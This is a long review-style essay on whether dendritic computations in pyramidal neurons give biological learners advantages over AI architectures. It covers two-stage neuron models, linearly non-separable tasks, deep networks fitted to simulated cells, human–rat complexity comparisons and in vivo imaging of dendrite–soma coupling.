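# Do dendritic computations give biological learners advantages that current AI architectures lack?

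## Dendrites, artificial neurons and what would count as an advantage

Dendrites are the branching extensions through which a nerve cell receives most of its input. Other cells contact them at synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in the strength of these contacts. Many dendrites amplify their inputs and generate electrical spikes of their own, although neuroscientists long treated them as passive cables that carry current to the cell body, or soma. The units in the artificial neural networks behind current AI have no branches and just add up all their inputs. Whether artificial networks lose anything by omitting dendrites is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what is being compared.

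### The pyramidal neuron

The usual example is the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex and the hippocampus. One long apical dendrite rises from its soma towards the surface of the brain and ends in a cluster of fine branches called the tuft. Several shorter basal dendrites spread around the soma. When the voltage near the soma crosses a threshold, the cell fires an action potential, or somatic spike, which travels along its axon to other cells.

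Over 90 percent of the synapses on such cells are on the dendrites (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2021, *Drawing inspiration from biological dendrites to empower artificial neural networks*). A pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of cortex has about 10,000 excitatory synapses in rodents and, according to estimates from models, 20,000 to 30,000 in humans (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*). A single synapse has little effect by itself. Simulations in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) predict that about 134 synapses must be active at the same moment for the cell to have an even chance of firing.

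According to *Local processors* (2026), a review of dendrites and AI by Hu, Glatz and Palmer, the basal dendrites mainly get feedforward input from the senses, while the apical dendrites mainly get contextual feedback from other brain areas.

Dendritic spikes come in three kinds, which differ in the channels that carry them, how far they spread and how long they last.

- NMDA spikes depend on a receptor whose pore a magnesium ion normally plugs. Current flows only if the transmitter glutamate has bound to the receptor and the membrane around it is already depolarized enough to expel the magnesium. In practice several neighbouring synapses have to be active together. The spike spreads about 30 micrometres along its branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds.
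- Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, last from tens to hundreds of milliseconds and spread widely. When one reaches the soma, it can make the cell fire a burst of action potentials.
- Sodium spikes are over in a millisecond or two. They can arise anywhere in the tree and often stay close to where they began.

Several NMDA spikes can help set off a calcium spike. A somatic spike also travels back into the dendrites, and if it arrives while the tuft is receiving feedback, the two together can trigger a calcium spike and a burst. The burst therefore indicates that sensory input and context arrived at about the same time.

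### From the point neuron to the two-stage neuron

The standard unit of artificial networks descends from the McCulloch–Pitts model of 1943 and ignores the tree altogether:

h = f(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i, wᵢ is its weight (the model's version of synaptic strength), b is a constant called the bias, and f is a nonlinear function. In the simplest case f is a threshold, so the output is 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. Many modern networks use a function that leaves positive sums as they are and sets negative ones to zero. Either way, the model computes one sum over all the inputs and ignores where on the cell each input lands, which is why it is called a "point neuron".

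A two-stage neuron inserts a step. Each branch k sums only its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function g, and the soma then adds up the branches:

yₖ = g(Σ wᵢxᵢ, taken over the inputs on branch k)

h = f(Σₖ vₖyₖ + b)

The weight vₖ expresses how strongly branch k drives the soma. If g passed its input along unchanged, the two lines would reduce to a single sum with weights vₖwᵢ, and the cell would be a point neuron, however many branches it had.

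The equations have some support from biology. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a hippocampal pyramidal cell in detail and found that a formula of this form predicted its firing rate, with several dozen thin terminal dendrites as the branches and an S-shaped curve as g. Later work fitted much deeper networks to single cells. Polsky, Mel and Schiller tested the idea in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells* (2004). They placed two stimulating electrodes beside thin dendrites of rat cortical neurons and compared the response to both at once with the sum of the separate responses. When both electrodes stimulated nearby sites on one branch, the combined response followed an S-shaped curve. Weak responses added up, stronger ones produced more than double the expected sum, and very strong ones fell somewhat short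 of it. When the electrodes stimulated different branches, the responses added almost linearly. Blocking NMDA receptors removed the amplification in seven cells out of ten.

These recordings came from brain tissue in a dish, and the equations simplify how real dendritic trees behave. Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, report that isolated dendritic events seem much rarer in living animals than early work suggested, and that modelling suggests substantially fewer independent subunits than branches. It is therefore uncertain how many terms the outer sum should have for a real cell.

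### A task that no single point neuron can do

*All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* (Cazé, 2022) describes a small task that separates the two models. Inputs 1 to 4, relabelled here, stand for red, round, long and yellow. The cell should fire for 1 and 2 together (something red and round) and for 3 and 4 together (something long and yellow), but stay silent for 1 and 3 together and for 2 and 4 together. Every input belongs to one firing pair and one silent pair, so no single input indicates whether the cell should fire.

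Suppose a point neuron fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold Θ. The two firing pairs require

w₁ + w₂ > Θ and w₃ + w₄ > Θ, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ > 2Θ.

The two silent pairs require

w₁ + w₃ ≤ Θ and w₂ + w₄ ≤ Θ, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≤ 2Θ.

The same four weights would have to total both more than 2Θ and at most 2Θ. No weights, positive or negative, can do this, so training cannot find them. Mathematicians call such tasks linearly non-separable. The proof assumes that more summed input never lowers the output, so it does not rule out a unit whose response falls again at high input.

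Inputs 1 and 2 are now on branch A, inputs 3 and 4 are on branch B, and every weight is 1. Each branch outputs 1 if its sum reaches 2, and 0 otherwise. The soma fires if at least one branch outputs 1.

| Active inputs | Sum on A | Sum on B | Branch outputs (A, B) | Soma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | fires |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 0, 1 | fires |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | silent |
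| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | silent |

A point neuron with these weights receives a total of 2 in all four rows and cannot tell them apart.

The branches do not need to spike. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 arrive on one branch and 2 and 4 on another, each branch's output is capped at 1, and the soma fires only at a total of 2. Each firing pair then activates both branches and reaches 2, while each silent pair activates only one branch and stops at 1. Passive dendrites saturate in roughly this way. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (2013), Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin proved that with enough saturating branches a neuron can compute every yes-or-no function that excitatory inputs alone allow. In *Demonstration that sublinear dendrites enable linearly non-separable computations* (2024), experimenters released glutamate at chosen spots on interneurons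 of the cerebellum and showed that single cells could carry out this kind of feature binding.

However, three point neurons can do it too if one receives inputs 1 and 2, another receives inputs 3 and 4, and both feed the third. Every line of the arithmetic is the same as in the table. Mathematically, a two-stage neuron is a small network of point neurons with restricted wiring.

### Learning the weights

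The weights and wiring in the example were chosen in advance, but a brain or a network has to find them. To do so, it must solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how each synapse should change so that the whole network performs better. This is easy for one neuron with a known target. The delta rule, Δwᵢ = η(r* − r)xᵢ, changes each weight by the gap between the target output r* and the actual output r, multiplied by the activity of that input, xᵢ, and a learning rate η. But a neuron in the middle of a network has no target of its own, and it influences behaviour through many other cells. A reward signal broadcast to the whole brain is the same for neurons that helped and neurons that got in the way. Francioni and colleagues, in the preprint *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, therefore stress vectorized teaching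 signals, which differ from neuron to neuron. They regard the brain's solution as unknown.

Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation. The network first computes its output from the input, layer by layer. The algorithm then compares the output with the target and passes the error backwards. In the notation of von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, the errors of one layer are

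e = r′ · Wᵀe↑

where e↑ holds the errors of the layer above, Wᵀ is the matrix of weights leading up to that layer, used in reverse, and r′ is the slope of each neuron's output function. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the neuron it feeds and the activity of the neuron it comes from. A synapse in a brain has no obvious access to these quantities. The rule is nonlocal in space, because the feedback has to pass through the strengths of the forward synapses. It is also nonlocal in time, because errors arrive only after activity has crossed the whole network, and by then the neuron may be doing something else. A computer keeps weights and activities in memory, so neither point stops it. For biology they are serious obstacles, and several theories propose that dendrites get round them by holding feedback apart from ordinary input.

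Sample efficiency means how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Chavlis and Poirazi (2021) contrasted brains, which learn from few examples, with deep networks, which typically required large training sets. This comparison is hard to make fairly because an animal that learns something in one trial already has evolved circuits and a lifetime of experience, and a pretrained network has already learned from its training data. Isolating the effect of dendrites would require learners that start with the same prior knowledge. Sample efficiency is also distinct from parameter efficiency, which is how few trainable weights a network needs, so a network with very few weights may still need a vast number of examples.

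Continual learning is learning a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* (Pagkalos, Makarov and Poirazi, 2023) explains why this can fail when a network learns task A and then trains only on task B. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error on B without protecting the values needed for A, so performance on A can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Dendrites could provide a remedy, since learning B would not disturb A if the two tasks changed synapses on different branches. Networks of point neurons also have remedies, such as elastic weight consolidation, which makes the weights that mattered most for A harder to change.

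### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that dendrites make neurons more powerful can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a neuron with dendrites outperforms a single point neuron. The four-input task proves this, and it also holds for larger tasks. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained model neurons to sort 200-channel signals into four classes that differed only in which channels varied together. A linear classifier got about 35 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model neuron with a single compartment did about as badly, while neurons with deep enough dendritic trees came close to the best possible score.

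A stronger claim is that a dendritic neuron outperforms a network of point neurons that uses the same resources. Chavlis and Poirazi grant that such networks can perform the same computations, but argue that dendrites save resources because extra cells need space, axons and energy. Experiments so far support this claim only under some conditions. In the study by Jones and colleagues, deep dendritic trees outscored ordinary multilayer networks with as many weights, until performance levelled off near the ceiling. But the trees could rewire themselves during training, while the sparse comparison network kept its random wiring. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a textbook statistical method that compares exactly these correlations, also solved the task perfectly. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition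 and morphology*, compared neurons with and without trees on image classification, using the same number of synaptic contacts for both. The trees helped in small populations. With 64 neurons and the largest number of contacts, a small benefit remained when branches added their inputs, but there was no clear benefit when inhibition acted by division. Resources are also hard to match because, as Safaai and colleagues point out, a network that ends up with few connections may need a much larger pool of candidate weights while it trains.

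The strongest claim is that dendrites give brains something that today's trained AI systems lack. Only this claim answers the question of whether biological learners have an advantage over current AI. Neither of the weaker claims implies it, because AI systems contain many point neurons and their designers can often add more. Von Hünerbein and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own field. They write that showing a neuron is equivalent to a deep network explains how dendrites are useful but not why they would be necessary, and that one could even take it as evidence that point neurons suffice. They argue instead that dendrites are necessary because, without compartments, neurons could not run a learning method as powerful as backpropagation using only local signals. If they are right, dendrites let brains approximate a method that AI systems already use in full. That would explain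 how brains match backpropagation, but a claim that they outperform it would need separate evidence. Hu and colleagues, who are sympathetic to dendritic designs, acknowledge that local learning rules have yet to match backpropagation on large image and language benchmarks.

An advantage could still lie in what a system can compute, how efficiently it computes, or how it learns. There is little room for an advantage in what it can compute, because a large enough two-layer network of threshold units can already represent every yes-or-no function. There is more room in efficiency, though a design that saves resources in a brain may not save them on a chip. Brains use energy for each active synapse, whereas graphics processors are built for dense arithmetic and may gain little when most units are silent, which is why Hu and colleagues expect that dendritic energy savings would need specialized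 hardware. Learning matters most for capability, because a network that could represent a solution may still need too many examples to find it, or may lose it when the next task arrives. To count as an advantage over current AI, a dendritic learner would have to beat the best learner without dendrites on the same experience, not just a plain network trained by backpropagation.

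## Models of single neurons: how much one cell can compute

Much of the evidence that single neurons are powerful comes from tests in which researchers feed one cell a large amount of input and look for the smallest artificial network that turns the same input into the same output. The cell is in effect a point neuron if a single unit is enough, but it is doing something a point neuron cannot if the network needs many units in several layers.

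These tests use a detailed simulation of a neuron because nobody can control thousands of synapses individually on a living cell. The researchers divide the traced shape of a real neuron into many short compartments, with equations for the ion channels in each compartment and the current between neighbours. They activate synapses at random all over the dendritic tree, record the voltage and spikes at the soma, and train artificial networks on these recordings.

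### Fitting networks to a neuron

The two-layer formula of Poirazi and colleagues came from an early test of this kind. It described the cell's firing rate when dozens of synapses on the apical dendrites were active at high frequency, but not the timing of individual spikes.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from rat cortex and tried to predict with artificial neural networks whether it would fire in each millisecond. They scored each network by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

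The researchers first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a model point neuron that sums its inputs, lets the sum leak away over time and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit reproduced it almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was much harder to reproduce. They kept adding layers, with up to 256 units in each, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021). Ordinary fully connected networks failed at every size they tried. Only a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment and passes the resulting time courses to the next layer, matched the neuron well.

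| Simulated neuron | Smallest network found to fit it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal neuron with NMDA receptors | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for the complete cell.

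Removing the NMDA receptors reduced the number of layers the fitted network needed from seven to one, even though the cell kept its shape and calcium channels. This makes sense because NMDA spikes need neighbouring synapses to be active together, so the effect of one synapse depends on which others nearby were recently active. Without the receptors, the fitted network's weights for synapses on the apical tuft were close to zero, so the tuft had hardly any influence on the cell's output.

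The team also found that a network with one hidden layer of four units could fit a single mouse dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses. One unit responded most when the synapses became active in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the soma, which shows that even one branch is sensitive to the order of its inputs.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from Beniaguev and colleagues' research centre in Jerusalem, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 point neurons, and people have used such figures to estimate the brain's computing power. The range fits the table, since five layers of 128 units contain 640 units and seven contain 896. However, Beniaguev and colleagues stress that the size of the fitted network is only an upper bound. They searched two families of network, and their training may have missed a much smaller one.

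More importantly for learning, they also point out that only the input weights of the network that imitates a neuron correspond to synapses, whereas training an ordinary deep network changes the weights of every layer. The deeper layers of the imitating network represent the cell's shape and channels, which their model treats as fixed. A cell that takes seven layers to imitate therefore cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can.

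### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the method into a way of comparing cells. This was the preprint of a study that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Rather than enlarge the network until it fitted, they always used three layers of 128 units and measured how poorly this network imitated each cell. Their functional complexity index is

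FCI = log₁₀(1000 · (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 · (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2. A cell scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9.

The sample was 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. The team adjusted the random input so that every cell fired about once per second, because a difference in firing rates could have distorted the index. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. The published values for each cell, listed on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, run from 0.31 to 0.43 for humans and from 0.19 to 0.25 for rats, so every human cell scored above every rat cell. The highest-scoring cells were those in layer 2/3 in humans and, by a small margin, those in layer 5 in rats.

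The index magnifies small differences in AUC. Converted back, the two averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. Out of every thousand silent milliseconds, the network ranked about six above a typical real spike in the human cells and about three in the rat cells. That is a clear difference, and because spikes are so rare, a network with these scores still misses some of them. But the same three-layer network came fairly close to the behaviour of all 24 cells. *The Secret of Human Intelligence...* (Steigman, 2026), an announcement for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presented the result as a difference between humans and other mammals, but rats were the only other species in the study.

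Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to the size of the dendritic tree and to the synapses. Human layer 2/3 neurons have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, against 5.5 in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. When the team gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human shapes still scored higher, but by less. Across the cells, the total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the index. The number of branches between two forks accounted for only 29 percent, which suggests that adding forks does little unless the tree is also large. The best four of 58 shape measurements together accounted for 88 percent. A linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit any 24 values, so the team's report that 23 measurements explain the index completely is uninformative.

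For the synapses, the key quantity is how sharply NMDA receptors respond to voltage. In the model, the share of their conductance that is available at voltage V is

B = 1 / (1 + 0.28 · exp(−γV))

At low voltage the exponential is large and magnesium blocks nearly all the current. As the voltage rises, B rises towards 1. A larger γ makes B rise more steeply, so the receptors behave more like a switch. In the model, human synapses had a larger γ and stronger conductances than rat synapses. On one branch of a human cell, the human synapses went from adding up weakly to amplifying each other at around 35 simultaneous inputs. Rat synapses on the same branch showed no such jump with 50 inputs.

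Aizenbud and colleagues attribute most of the synaptic effect to the steeper NMDA response, but their own tests suggest that steepness alone has little effect. Cells with rat conductances and the human steepness parameter (γ) scored only slightly above cells with rat synapses, and so did cells with human conductances and the rat γ. The large increase appeared only when both were human. Aizenbud and colleagues also cite Testa-Silva and colleagues (2022), who did not find a steeper response in human receptors.

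The simulated cells differ from real ones in ways that could move the result in either direction. Their dendrites had no sodium or calcium channels, so NMDA receptors were the only source of dendritic spikes. Aizenbud and colleagues gave human and rat membranes the same capacitance, although *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* had reported a human value about half the standard one. They acknowledge that the scores also depend on the choice of network, but the ranking of the cells hardly changed when they repeated part of the test with networks of two or seven layers.

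### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

The spikes missing from those simulations may include an unusual kind found in the human cortex. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon and colleagues recorded from tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They found calcium spikes in the apical dendrites that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger.

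A human dendrite can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which means "one or the other but not both", because its response falls again at high input. Like the four-input task, XOR is linearly non-separable, so a standard point neuron cannot compute it. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which either of two input pathways alone triggers a dendritic spike, but both together do not. Other parts of the same dendritic tree need several inputs at once to produce an NMDA spike, so they act like AND gates. The soma fires if any of these routes drives it strongly enough.

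Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power* was one of the headlines that followed. The operation itself is very cheap for an artificial network. Let R be the standard output function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Then

XOR(x, y) = R(x + y) − 2 · R(x + y − 1)

With one input active this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both active it gives 2 − 2 = 0, so two ordinary units and a sum can compute XOR. A single unit without branches could also compute it if its output function rose and then fell. The finding is surprising as biology, because it shows one compartment of one cell doing what textbooks had attributed to a network, but it does not identify an operation that AI systems lack. It is also unclear how often the cortex uses this operation, because the cancellation works only when X and Y are each close to the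 threshold.

### How much a cell can store

Branches can also increase a cell's memory capacity. A point neuron can store information only in the strengths of its synapses, since their position has no effect. If each branch has its own threshold, the cell's output also depends on which inputs share a branch, so the cell can store information by rewiring.

In the four-input task, for example, suppose all synapses are equally strong and each of two branches has room for two inputs. The inputs can be paired in three ways, and each pairing makes the cell fire for different combinations of inputs. A point neuron with the same four synapses has only one possible behaviour. With eight inputs on four branches, there are 105 possible pairings, so choosing one stores log₂ 105, or about 6.7 bits, without changing the strength of any synapse.

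Poirazi and Mel made this kind of count for cells of realistic size in *Impact of active dendrites and structural plasticity on the memory capacity of neural tissue* (2001). According to Makarov and colleagues, nonlinear branches combined with rewiring raised the capacity of a model neuron about tenfold. They also report that in models of hippocampal networks, a memory occupied significantly fewer neurons when one class of inhibitory cell had nonlinear dendrites. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* extended the count to humans. In simulations, a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, compared with about 14 in a rat cell. Treating these as the separate branches of a two-layer neuron gives the human cell the larger capacity.

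These estimates would be too high if real dendritic trees have fewer independent units than branches, as modelling and recordings from live animals suggest. The tenfold gain is also relative to a linear cell with the same number of synapses. Designers of artificial networks can add storage by adding weights, so for them the result concerns how many weights they need to store a given amount. That efficiency can still matter, since a brain has limited space for its memory.

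### From complexity to advantage

Being harder to imitate does not show that a neuron has more computational power, although Steigman draws that conclusion from the human–rat comparison, as many readers will. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the roughly one million on-off patterns of 20 inputs and builds a device that gives those answers. No rule connects the answers, so a network could imitate the device only by memorizing the whole table. The device would be extremely complex by any test of imitation, but useless. Beniaguev and colleagues were more careful, offering network size as an index of the computations a neuron *could* perform, under certain assumptions.

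How complex a neuron looks also depends on which part of its output the network has to match. A two-layer formula was enough to predict the firing rate of a hippocampal cell, while predicting millisecond spike timing in a cortical cell took at least five layers. The cells were different, so the layer counts are not strictly comparable, but firing rates are clearly easier to predict. If the neurons that receive the spikes respond mainly to rates, some of the extra layers reproduce detail that has no effect on behaviour.

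How complex a neuron appears also depends on its input. Synapses in a working brain are active in patterns, unlike the random, evenly spread activity that is convenient for training a network. In *Global and multiplexed dendritic computations under in vivo-like conditions* (2018), Ujfalussy and colleagues used input modelled on activity in living animals and fitted the voltage at the soma with formulas of increasing complexity. A simple formula, close to a point neuron, predicted the voltage with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up all the inputs linearly and passing the total through one nonlinear function for the whole tree. Aizenbud and colleagues object that this study considered only the voltage below the threshold for spikes. The objection has some force, because a formula can follow the small fluctuations well and still miss the rare moments when the cell fires. But the result shows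 that a neuron with an elaborate tree can behave simply for much of the time.

A better test would be whether dendrites can carry out a useful function. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using the fitted network to teach a simulated neuron to recognize handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. Jin and colleagues (2022), whose work Makarov and colleagues describe, used photographs of natural scenes to work out how a neuron should combine input from its own patch of the image with input from the surroundings to detect the edges of objects. When they placed the two kinds of input on different stretches of a simulated cell's basal dendrites, NMDA receptors combined them in a way that closely matched this ideal. Poleg-Polsky (2019) found that when inputs often fired for the wrong stimulus, model cells with active dendrites identified the direction of movement better than cells that summed linearly,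 because the extra threshold on each branch filtered out some of the mistakes. Dendritic nonlinearities were useful in both studies, but neither showed that a few point neurons would do worse.

Some neuroscientists have doubted that dendritic complexity has a purpose. The best-known expression of this doubt is the title of Häusser and Mel's paper *Dendrites: bug or feature?* (2003). A neuron needs long branches just to reach thousands of axons, and signals from distant synapses fade on their way to the soma. Some dendritic channels may only compensate for this loss, so that a synapse has about the same influence wherever it is. Such a neuron would be very hard to simulate in detail but would still act much like a point neuron.

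In *Are dendrites conceptually useful?* (2022), Larkum, who also co-authored the human XOR study, argues that the point neuron misses how real neurons operate and holds back theories of the brain. He rejects the view that, even if dendrites compute, a theory could replace each cell with a small network of point neurons and lose only details of the hardware. He may well be right, but a concept that is essential for explaining how brains work can still be unnecessary for building a machine that performs as well.

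Poirazi, who has argued for the importance of dendrites for more than two decades, accepts the replacement argument. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring* interview (September 2026), Poirazi said that enough point neurons can solve every computational problem known so far. The differences found to date are in the number of units, not the quality of the solutions, though Poirazi would love to see someone prove otherwise. The advantage Poirazi claims for dendrites is efficiency, since the brain runs on about 20 watts.

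The number of point neurons needed to replace a cortical neuron depends on what they have to do. Replacing every cortical neuron with 600 to 900 units would preserve the millisecond timing of each cell, including any timing that serves no purpose. A network that only has to perform the same task could solve it another way, so it may need far fewer units. Imitation tests cannot show how many fewer, because the neuron has no task to perform. They also cannot measure how fast the neuron learns, because only the artificial network is trained, while the simulated neuron responds to random input with fixed synapses.

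## Recordings in behaving animals: whether dendrites act apart from the cell body

Recordings from living animals can show what dendrites do while the brain is working, which the imitation tests cannot. If every dendrite were active only when its cell body was, and in proportion to it, a recording from the cell body would capture nearly everything about the cell, and the abilities that dendrites show in a dish would matter little. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for moments when activity in the dendrites and the cell body differs. They have found some, but how often these occur depends on the cell, the distance from the cell body and what the animal is doing.

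### What calcium and voltage imaging can resolve

A thin dendritic branch is about a micrometre across, so it is very hard to record from one using an electrode while an animal moves. Experimenters instead give neurons the gene for a fluorescent protein and film the cells through a microscope.

Most studies use a calcium indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Strong depolarization opens calcium channels, so a flash usually marks a spike or a burst of spikes. But the flash lasts much longer than a spike in the cell body, so if a dendrite and its cell body become active a few milliseconds apart, calcium imaging generally cannot show which came first. It also misses small voltage changes, including the dips through which inhibition may block an input, according to the review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*.

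A voltage indicator changes brightness with the membrane voltage itself and can follow it within milliseconds. According to the same review, this speed has drawbacks. Strong light bleaches the indicator, which limits how long a recording can last, and the microscope has to scan so fast that it can cover only a few cells. Movement and blood flow add false signals.

With either method, the main difficulty is that somatic spikes travel back into the dendrites, which can make the dendrites look less or more independent than they are. If a branch combines its inputs in an elaborate way and makes the cell fire, the returning spike then activates much of the dendritic tree, so the branch seems only to copy the soma. Returning spikes also weaken with distance and may die out before they reach the tips, leaving the distant dendrites silent while the soma is active, even though no dendrite has computed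 anything.

Measurement noise makes dendrites look more independent than they are. The observed correlation between dendrite and soma is roughly

r_observed = r_true · √(q_d · q_s)

where q_d and q_s are the shares of the variation in the dendritic and somatic recordings that reflect real activity. Suppose a dendrite copies its soma perfectly, so that r_true is 1, but only 50 percent of the variation in its recording is real, compared with 90 percent for the soma. The observed correlation is then √0.45, or about 0.67. If thin, distant branches give the noisiest recordings, coupling will appear to weaken with distance even in a cell where it does not. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence. It is much more telling if a dendrite responds to different things from its soma, or takes on a new response before the soma does.

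### Place cells when the reward or the environment changes

*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026) reports both of these. The team filmed the voltage along the dendrites and somata of pyramidal cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, while mice ran through virtual environments to find drops of water. The cells were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location (the cell's place field). Experimenters can therefore compare where the mouse is when a dendrite is active with where it is when the soma is active, then change the environment and see whether the dendrite or the soma changes first.

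The results depended on what the experimenters changed. *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) describes the overall pattern, and *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes how it varied with distance from the cell body.

| Condition | Soma | Dendrites near the soma | Distant dendrites |
|---|---|---|---|
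| Familiar space | keeps its pattern | generally match the soma | generally match the soma |
| Reward moves within a familiar space | adjusts quickly | change faster than distant ones | change slowly, and some keep the old pattern |
| Whole environment is new | changes late | change late, like the soma | change first |

When the mice rested after the run, dendrites that had been active together during it were active together again during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronized activity that many neuroscientists link to memory storage. Noguchi and colleagues conclude that the dendritic tree consists of several independent units, which couple to the cell body or separate from it depending on the task.

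Spikes that travel back from the soma cannot easily explain this. They bring the soma's own pattern into the dendrites, so they could not give the dendrites a pattern that the soma no longer shows or does not yet show.

Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist at the French institute Inserm whom Mesa interviewed, raised a harder objection. The pyramidal cells of CA3 excite one another so densely that some of what looks like computation in one cell's dendrites may come from the surrounding network. If the other cells have already formed a map of the new environment, their spikes could depolarize the recorded cell's dendrites at the new locations, but too weakly to make the soma fire. As the synapses strengthen, the soma eventually crosses its threshold, and the new map appears to have started in the dendrites. A cell with entirely passive dendrites could behave like this. The differences with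 distance could also come from differences in input, since the outermost CA3 dendrites receive most of their input from the entorhinal cortex, the middle ones from other CA3 cells and the innermost ones from the dentate gyrus.

The dendrites still carried information that the soma's output did not, but the objection casts doubt on whether they computed it. To settle this, experimenters would have to silence the recurrent input or show that a branch transforms a known input in a way that simple summing cannot. Attila Losonczy, who led the study, told Mesa that the team is still trying to work out the mechanism. One candidate, from unpublished simulations of rat cortex by Eilif Muller's group, is that synapses far from the soma can strengthen without any somatic spike, while those near it need dozens of precisely timed pairings.

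The study is the first to show this kind of dissociation with voltage imaging. Mesa's article presents it as the first evidence from living animals that dendrites play a separate role, but O'Hare and colleagues (2022) had already reported, using calcium imaging, that apical dendrites in CA1, the neighbouring part of the hippocampus, function as separate units.

### Evidence that dendrites mostly follow the soma

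Most recordings before 2026 suggested that dendrites act much less independently of the cell body. Two calcium-imaging studies from 2019 examined layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice: *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* by Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort, and *Widespread and highly correlated somato-dendritic activity in cortical layer 5 neurons* by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues. Both teams found that the apical dendrites and the soma were usually active together, and that neither running nor visual stimulation weakened this coupling. In the study by Francioni, who later led the brain-computer interface study of dendritic teaching signals, and colleagues, calcium events became rarer from the soma towards the tuft, as one would expect if some spikes travelling back from the soma died out on the way.

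Dendrites can be active even when they are tightly coupled to the soma. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues also recorded from brain tissue in a dish, where the dendritic calcium signals reflected spikes generated in the dendrite, set off either by dendritic input or by rapid bursts from the soma. They therefore took the high correlation as a sign that active dendrites take part in the cell's activity nearly all the time. If so, a dendrite could be essential to the cell's output without ever carrying a signal separate from the soma's.

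In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) review the wider literature and find, like Makarov and colleagues, that local dendritic activity is relatively modest in awake animals. In CA1, dendritic signals without matching activity in the cell body are fairly rare, though their frequency varies with novelty, learning and the part of the dendritic tree. Some of these local signals appeared before the cell body developed a place field, much as Noguchi and colleagues found in new environments.

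Raus Balind and colleagues then used calcium imaging to study the same cell type as Noguchi and colleagues. They trained mice to run along two virtual corridors with the reward at a different distance in each, and imaged 34 active CA3 cells in 15 mice, including dendrites up to about 400 micrometres from the soma. Events in one part of a cell usually appeared in the others too. In every pair of dendrite and soma, larger dendritic events tended to accompany larger somatic events. This relationship was strong within about 100 micrometres of the soma and weaker further out. Across 290 pairs, the rank correlation between distance and coupling strength was about −0.5.

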